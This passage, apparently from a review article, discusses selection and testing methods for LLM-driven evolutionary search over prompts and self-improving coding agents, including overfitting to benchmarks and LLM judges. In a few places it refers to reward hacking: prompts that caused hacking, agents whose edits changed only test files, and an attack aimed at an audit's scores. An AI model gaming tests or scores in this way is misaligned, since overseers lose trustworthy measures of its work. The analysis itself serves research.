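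The interface included short descriptions of the edits, which two participants found the most helpful information, but they were easy to miss. The interface could compare a program only with its parent, so an experienced user on the research team wrote scores down by hand to make other comparisons. That user also routinely pasted code into ChatGPT to ask what the idea behind it was.

Liang and colleagues built EvoMaestro to address these problems. It gives an overview of the population, explains and compares individual programs, and lets the user suggest an edit, merge ideas or stop a line of development during the run. In a study with 12 participants, it improved their understanding of the search and reduced their mental workload compared with ShinkaEvolve's interface. But many of its explanations come from an LLM, so users who rely on them need a way to detect wrong ones.

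### Testing whether a reader understands

One way to test understanding is to ask a reader to predict what removing a part will do, then remove it. A reader relying on Thompson's wiring diagram would have failed this test, because the diagram implied that the unconnected cells did not matter. The edited Word Chain prompts are a partial success, since the LLM found instructions that caused much of the hacking, but the remaining 25% shows that it missed some causes.

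Rakotonirina and colleagues ran a related test in which they marked the tokens that seemed important in their strange prompts. The marked tokens had a median of 2 replacements that left the output unchanged, compared with 15 for the others. Their judgments were therefore informative, but the annotators were the paper's own four authors. They could also see the text that each prompt had produced, which made their task easier than predicting the effect of a change before seeing the result.

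For an agent's scaffold, the test also needs a baseline. If only 4 of 20 parts affect the score, someone who always predicts "no effect" will be right 80% of the time without understanding anything. Predictions about particular tasks are more informative. Suppose the DGM's retry step helps only because it catches attempts that changed nothing or changed only test files. Removing it should then lower performance only on tasks where the first attempt ended that way. A consistent loss on other tasks would mean the step also helps in some way its description leaves out.

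## Selection and testing methods that carry over

If nobody can tell from a candidate's code whether it will work on new tasks, the search depends heavily on how it tests candidates and chooses parents. GP researchers developed several remedies that change only those two steps. These should transfer to LLM systems more easily than advice about mutation or population size, because they depend little on how the edits are generated. Developers have mostly adopted them to save money or to keep the search from getting stuck, and have seldom checked whether they reduce overfitting.

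### Changing the test cases during the search

If the fitness cases never change, a population has many generations to adapt to their quirks. One remedy is to draw a new random subset of cases each generation and score every program on it. A program that fits only one subset will probably lose its advantage in the next generation.

In 2013, Ivo Gonçalves and Sara Silva tested an extreme version on three pharmaceutical datasets. Some generations used a single random case, and others used all the training data. Most variants overfitted less than standard GP and predicted new cases better. The evolved programs were also short.

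Subsets save computing time too. If each program runs on 10% of the cases, the same budget covers ten times as many programs. Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector found that subsampling with lexicase selection, a method explained below, solved more programming problems for the same number of program runs. They also found evidence against the idea that it worked by reducing overfitting. The main benefit came from examining more programs, each less thoroughly. A better final score therefore doesn't show that subsampling has reduced overfitting.

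GEPA draws a new minibatch for every proposed prompt, but it still chooses parents and the final prompt on a fixed validation set. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that future versions could change which part of the validation set they use over time, but their aim is to save rollouts.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) tests agents on one task at a time, and different agents get different tasks. In GP, all the programs in a generation are tested on the same subset of cases. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% rate. If two equally good agents each attempt a separate random sample of ten tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 22 percentage points. If they attempt the same ten tasks, the standard error falls to 13 points. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports that HGM's method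 often gave high scores to agents that had drawn easier tasks. The paper's system, SIFT, compares agents on a fixed set of 50 tasks.

Scoring candidates on a shared subset of tasks gets expensive if the subset changes while old candidates can still be chosen as parents, because the search has to rescore them. Rescoring 40 archived agents on ten new tasks takes 400 task runs, or about $2,300 at the DGM's price.

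The closest thing to a direct test in a recent system is the attack on a small audit described earlier. The attack failed when the audit drew a fresh subsample each time, but it targeted the scores deliberately. A proper test for agents would run the same search with fixed tasks and with changing tasks, then compare how far each winner's score falls on new tasks.

### Lexicase selection and GEPA's choice of parents

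Averaging over test cases hides which cases a program solves. A program that alone solves a hard case may have a poor average and never become a parent. Lexicase selection, which Spector introduced in 2012, avoids averages:

1. Put the test cases in a random order.
2. Keep only the candidates with the best score on the first case.
3. Among those, keep only the ones with the best score on the next case, and continue until one candidate remains or the cases run out. Break any remaining tie at random.

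The search shuffles the cases again for every parent it needs. In this example, scores run from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Average | Chance under lexicase | Chance under GEPA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 33% | 40% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 50% | 40% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 17% | 20% |

Three cases have six possible orders. If case 3 comes first, B wins at once. If case 1 comes first, A and B remain, and the next case decides between them. C wins only in the order 2, 3, 1, where it ties with A on case 2 and beats A on case 3. A search that always edited the candidate with the highest average would never choose C.

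GEPA's rule finds the leaders on each validation task, including ties, and removes any candidate that another dominates. It then draws a parent from the remaining candidates, each with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it leads. A and B each lead on two cases and C on one, so their chances are 40%, 40% and 20%. Unlike lexicase, GEPA's rule gives B no extra credit for being the sole leader on case 3.

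Neither method would choose a fourth candidate that scored 0.9 on all three cases, although it would have the highest average. GP researchers address this with a variant of lexicase that also keeps candidates with scores close to the best.

Helmuth, Spector and Matheson found in 2015 that genetic programming solved difficult problems more often with lexicase selection than with tournament selection. Agrawal and colleagues used the small model Qwen3 8B to compare GEPA's selection rule with two alternatives on four tasks. One alternative edited only the prompt with the best average score, and the other kept a pool of the best four prompts.

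| Choice of parents | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| Best prompt only | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
| Best four prompts | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| GEPA's rule | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

This directly tests whether the rule fixes the problem it was designed for. In the example that Agrawal and colleagues show, a search that edited only the best prompt found one improvement, then used the rest of its budget trying to refine it without success. GEPA's rule raised the average gain from 6.1 points to 12.4.

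The experiment has no version that picks parents at random, so it doesn't show that leading on individual tasks is what matters. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that claim. Its two methods drew parents uniformly at random from all the prompts that had passed a small test. One beat GEPA in eight of ten comparisons and the other in nine, though they also differed from GEPA in other ways.

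GEPA's rule can also favor prompts that were merely lucky. Lexicase in GP usually avoids this problem because most evolved programs give the same output every time. Suppose every prompt has a 2% chance of solving a task. After 50 prompts have tried it once each, there is a 64% chance that at least one has succeeded, and GEPA then treats that prompt as a leader. Running each task several times would reduce the problem but multiply the number of validation runs. Lexicase adds almost no computation, but it requires results on the same tasks for every candidate, which HGM doesn't have.

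### Archives, islands and novelty

The DGM's archive lets the search return to any working agent. Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with one version that always edits the latest working agent and another that always edits the best agent so far.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

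Roughly two-thirds of the gap between the first and last versions comes from being able to return to the best agent, so much of the archive's benefit is the ability to undo bad changes. Editing weaker agents as well adds 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. Three full DGM runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 8-point gain is larger than the full system's normal variation. The reduced versions may vary more.

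Later comparisons are less favourable to archives. The HGM experiments used newer models and also included SICA, which edits its best agent. The DGM led SICA by only two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench and by 1.7 points on Polyglot, and SICA's SWE-bench run failed before using half its budget.

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) compared editing the latest agent with choosing parents from an archive. Each search made ten edits, guided by ten SWE-bench tasks. On other tasks, the archive led by five tasks out of 110 in one of four comparisons and trailed by one or two tasks in the other three. A search has little time to get stuck in ten edits. The latest-agent run in the DGM experiment had more damage to undo, since only 32.5% of its agents could still edit code. An archive probably matters less when the model rarely breaks its own code.

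Islands are separate subpopulations that exchange programs only occasionally, so that one successful design can't take over the whole population. FunSearch periodically emptied the worst half of its islands and restarted them with good programs from the others. This is a plausible defence against premature convergence, but in the experiments by Beck, Ogren and Kobren described earlier, separate subpopulations brought no significant improvement. Those experiments covered only one mathematical problem, so islands could still help elsewhere.

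Novelty search rewards programs for behaving differently from earlier ones, whatever their scores. In 2010, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley found that GP with novelty search beat ordinary GP on an artificial-ant problem and on a deceptive maze, where moves that seem to lead toward the goal run into dead ends. It also evolved smaller program trees.

Zhang and colleagues call the factor 1/(1 + nᵢ) in the DGM's selection formula a "novelty bonus", but it depends only on how many working children an agent has. Two agents with the same number of working children get the same bonus, whether their code is identical or works in completely different ways. The DGM's results are therefore evidence for spreading edits across the archive but don't test novelty search.

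### Choosing parents by their descendants' results

A program's score measures how well it works now, which may be a poor predictor of whether further edits will improve it. In 1994, Lee Altenberg described evolvability in GP as a population's ability to produce variants fitter than any yet existing. Ordinary selection rewards evolvability only indirectly, through descendants that survive.

HGM makes this reward explicit. It pools the task results of an agent and all its descendants, together called a clade, and calculates the share of attempts that succeeded. Suppose agent P solved 15 of 30 tasks and its children solved 15 of 40, while agent Q solved 12 of 30 and its children 23 of 40. P's own score is higher, at 50% to Q's 40%. But P's clade succeeded in 43% of attempts and Q's in 50%, so HGM is more likely to edit Q next.

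To choose a parent, HGM draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its clade's success rate, then picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide when the clade has few results, so a little-tested agent still has a chance. HGM makes a new agent only when the number of task runs so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 runs, that allows about 55 agents, with an average of 15 runs each. The DGM gives most working agents 60 runs.

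Wang and colleagues checked how well each method's parent score predicted the best result among an agent's descendants. When they weighted agents by how much they had been tested, the correlation on SWE-bench was 0.78 for HGM, 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the DGM. They excluded the branch containing the best descendant from HGM's estimate, so that the estimate did not include the result it was predicting. Without the weighting, the correlation was 0.51 for HGM and 0.44 for SICA, though HGM's lead on Polyglot remained large. Each correlation comes from that method's own search, so the three figures describe different sets of agents.

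HGM's best agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%) and the DGM's solved 32 (53.3%). This gain in score is less clear than the saving in computing time. HGM also schedules its tests differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much its way of choosing parents contributed.

Rewarding agents for their descendants' average score could favour lineages that make only minor edits, much as bloat, in one theory, evolves because it protects against damaging edits. Three children that all score 50% have a higher average than three that score 70%, 30% and 30%, although the second group includes the best agent. HGM reduces this effect by testing successful agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average. Comparing the size of edits in HGM and DGM lineages would show whether any of the effect remains.

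### Why held-out sets wear out

Each time a search uses a held-out set to choose between candidates, a little information about the set's tasks leaks into the search, as also happens with SEAL's hidden audit. These leaks add up quickly. Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers were chosen at random, so no method can have a true accuracy above 50%. Someone submits 80 sets of random guesses and learns each set's exact score. They reverse every set that scored below 50%, then answer each question by majority vote. The vote will get about 69% of the 200 questions right, but only 50% of new ones.

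Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2015 called the reusable holdout. The analyst works with a training set and never sees the held-out set directly. For each candidate, a program compares the two scores:

- If they differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, the program returns the training score. The analyst learns almost nothing new about the held-out set.
- If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers.

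The held-out set lasts much longer because the search uses up the budget mainly when it overfits. In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues generated random data with labels that nothing could predict. An analyst who used an ordinary held-out set to help choose 500 variables got a classifier that seemed about 63% accurate on that set. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed near the true 50%.

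That experiment had 10,000 held-out examples, so scores varied by chance by about half a percentage point. With two sets of 200 agent tasks, the threshold would have to be around 10 points to avoid wasting the budget on noise, and smaller amounts of overfitting would go unnoticed. Running one agent on 10,000 tasks would cost about $58,000 at the DGM's price, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks.

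If a search with hundreds of steps checks a small held-out set at every step, the score on that set can therefore no longer be treated as unbiased. The practical alternative is to keep some tasks out of the search entirely and run only the starting agent and the winner on them. This works only once, because if the developers adjust the search after a disappointing result and try again, those tasks have become part of the selection.

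Two recent results show why the final check needs new tasks. In a longer HGM run, the success rate on the 500 tasks used for selection rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, a gain of 8.2 points. On 207 non-overlapping tasks from a related benchmark, the same agent gained 5.3 points over the starting agent. That gain is about a third smaller, a drop similar to the DGM's on Polyglot, though HGM's two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty.

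The full Polyglot benchmark of 225 tasks, which Fu and colleagues describe as held out, includes the 50 tasks that guided their search. In one run, the score on those 50 rose from 16% to 38%, while the score on all 225 rose from 20.0% to 31.1%. If the agent again solved 38% of the 50 when it attempted the full benchmark, its score on the other 175 rose by only about 8 percentage points.

### Cheaper substitutes for full tests

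A GP fitness case usually takes a fraction of a second to run. One SWE-bench task cost the DGM about $6, and GEPA uses most of its rollouts on validation. Developers therefore look for a test that takes little compute to choose which candidates to evaluate fully. Walter Tackett did this earlier in GP. He had each crossover produce a brood of children and used a test that took less compute to choose which ones to keep.

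Zhou and Cheng's search writes prompts first and validates them later. A new prompt enters the pool if it beats its parent on the three training questions that led to the revision. When the pool reaches 100 prompts, the search stops writing new ones, validates 20 from the pool in full and returns the best.

The first test is very weak. At least one of the three questions must be one the parent got wrong, which gives the child an advantage. If both have a 50% chance on every question, the child will pass about 39% of the time despite being no better. Most of the useful selection therefore has to come from the 20 full validations.

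Zhou and Cheng chose those 20 either at random or with a small neural network that predicted scores from the prompts' text, with a bonus for prompts unlike those already validated. Each method won five of ten comparisons, so the learned selector showed no consistent advantage. On average across five benchmarks, both methods beat GEPA with either model, even though GEPA had 30 validations.

The design has another advantage, which the paper doesn't emphasize. Validation scores never influence the writing of prompts, so the guarantee based on the number of candidates applies here, though it didn't quite apply to GEPA. For 100 prompts and 300 validation questions, the true score will be at most 11 points below the measured one, with 90% confidence. But Zhou and Cheng compare methods by their test scores and don't show how far the winners' scores fell from validation to test, so their results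 don't establish that the method reduces overfitting.

The new method also saves less time than one would expect from the number of validations. When both methods had 20 validations, the new one was faster in eight of ten comparisons, but writing the prompts often took longer than validating them.

**Asking a model to compare agents.** SIFT uses an LLM judge that reads the code of two agents and says which is better, without seeing the benchmark tasks or their results. A comparison costs $0.044 and a run on 50 Polyglot tasks $6.00. SIFT compares each new agent with up to ten strong ones and fits a strength θ to every agent so that

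P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

An agent with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. SIFT ranks agents by strength and by benchmark score, and uses both rankings to choose parents. It can start editing a promising agent before the agent's tests have finished.

On Polyglot, SIFT reached 29.8% without a judge and 35.1% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Three further runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. On TerminalBench, a set of long command-line tasks, Fu and colleagues selected agents in different ways and ran each on the full benchmark three times.

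| Agent | Tasks solved in the search, of 50 | Average on the full benchmark, of 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 | 26.0 |
| SIFT, highest search score | 19 | 25.0 |
| SIFT, judge's first choice | 18 | 32.7 |
| No judge, highest search score | 19 | 26.0 |

The five-task gains of both top scorers disappeared. Luck alone could have produced them, since if 30 agents were no better than the starting one and their scores were independent, the best of them would be expected to solve about 20 of the 50 tasks. The judge's reading of the code explains the case of SIFT's top scorer, whose main addition, a step for checking its own work, was switched off by default.

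The judge chose well, but this was only one search, and judges vary in accuracy. GPT-5's ranking of 20 agents agreed with their full scores about as well as GPT-5.4's (correlations of 0.71 and 0.72). Within its own top five, however, GPT-5 ordered only half the pairs correctly, no better than chance, while GPT-5.4 ordered all of its pairs correctly. A weak judge may therefore be good enough to guide a search but still be unreliable for picking the best agent at the end.

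A search can also overfit to its judge, for example by selecting features that are described well but don't help. The correlation of 0.72 comes from a search that the judge had guided, so the judge was still useful after about 30 edits, but this is little evidence about a search with hundreds. Developers could check for overfitting by fully testing a few randomly chosen agents at intervals and comparing the results with the judge's ranking.

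Yang and colleagues removed the benchmark from the search in SelfSearch. An agent reads records of earlier attempts to edit its own code, including failed edits and awkward tool calls, and then makes its next revision. The researchers ran two lineages for ten generations and tested the final agent from each, without using scores to select it. Because the search uses no benchmark scores, it can't overfit to them or exploit a flaw in the scorer.

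The two agents' average score beat the starting agent's in all six combinations of model family and benchmark. The searches cost $6.52 and $4.03. On SWE-bench Verified with GPT models, however, one agent solved only three more tasks out of 120 than the starting agent, and the other solved no more. With DeepSeek models, one agent did slightly worse than the starting agent on a multilingual benchmark.

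The starting agent, adapted from the DGM's, could edit a file only by replacing all of it. The GPT agents began by adding ways to replace a single passage and view a range of lines. The DGM had found the same two improvements using benchmark scores. An agent can discover that it needs them just by trying to edit a long file, but it may need a benchmark to find less obvious improvements.
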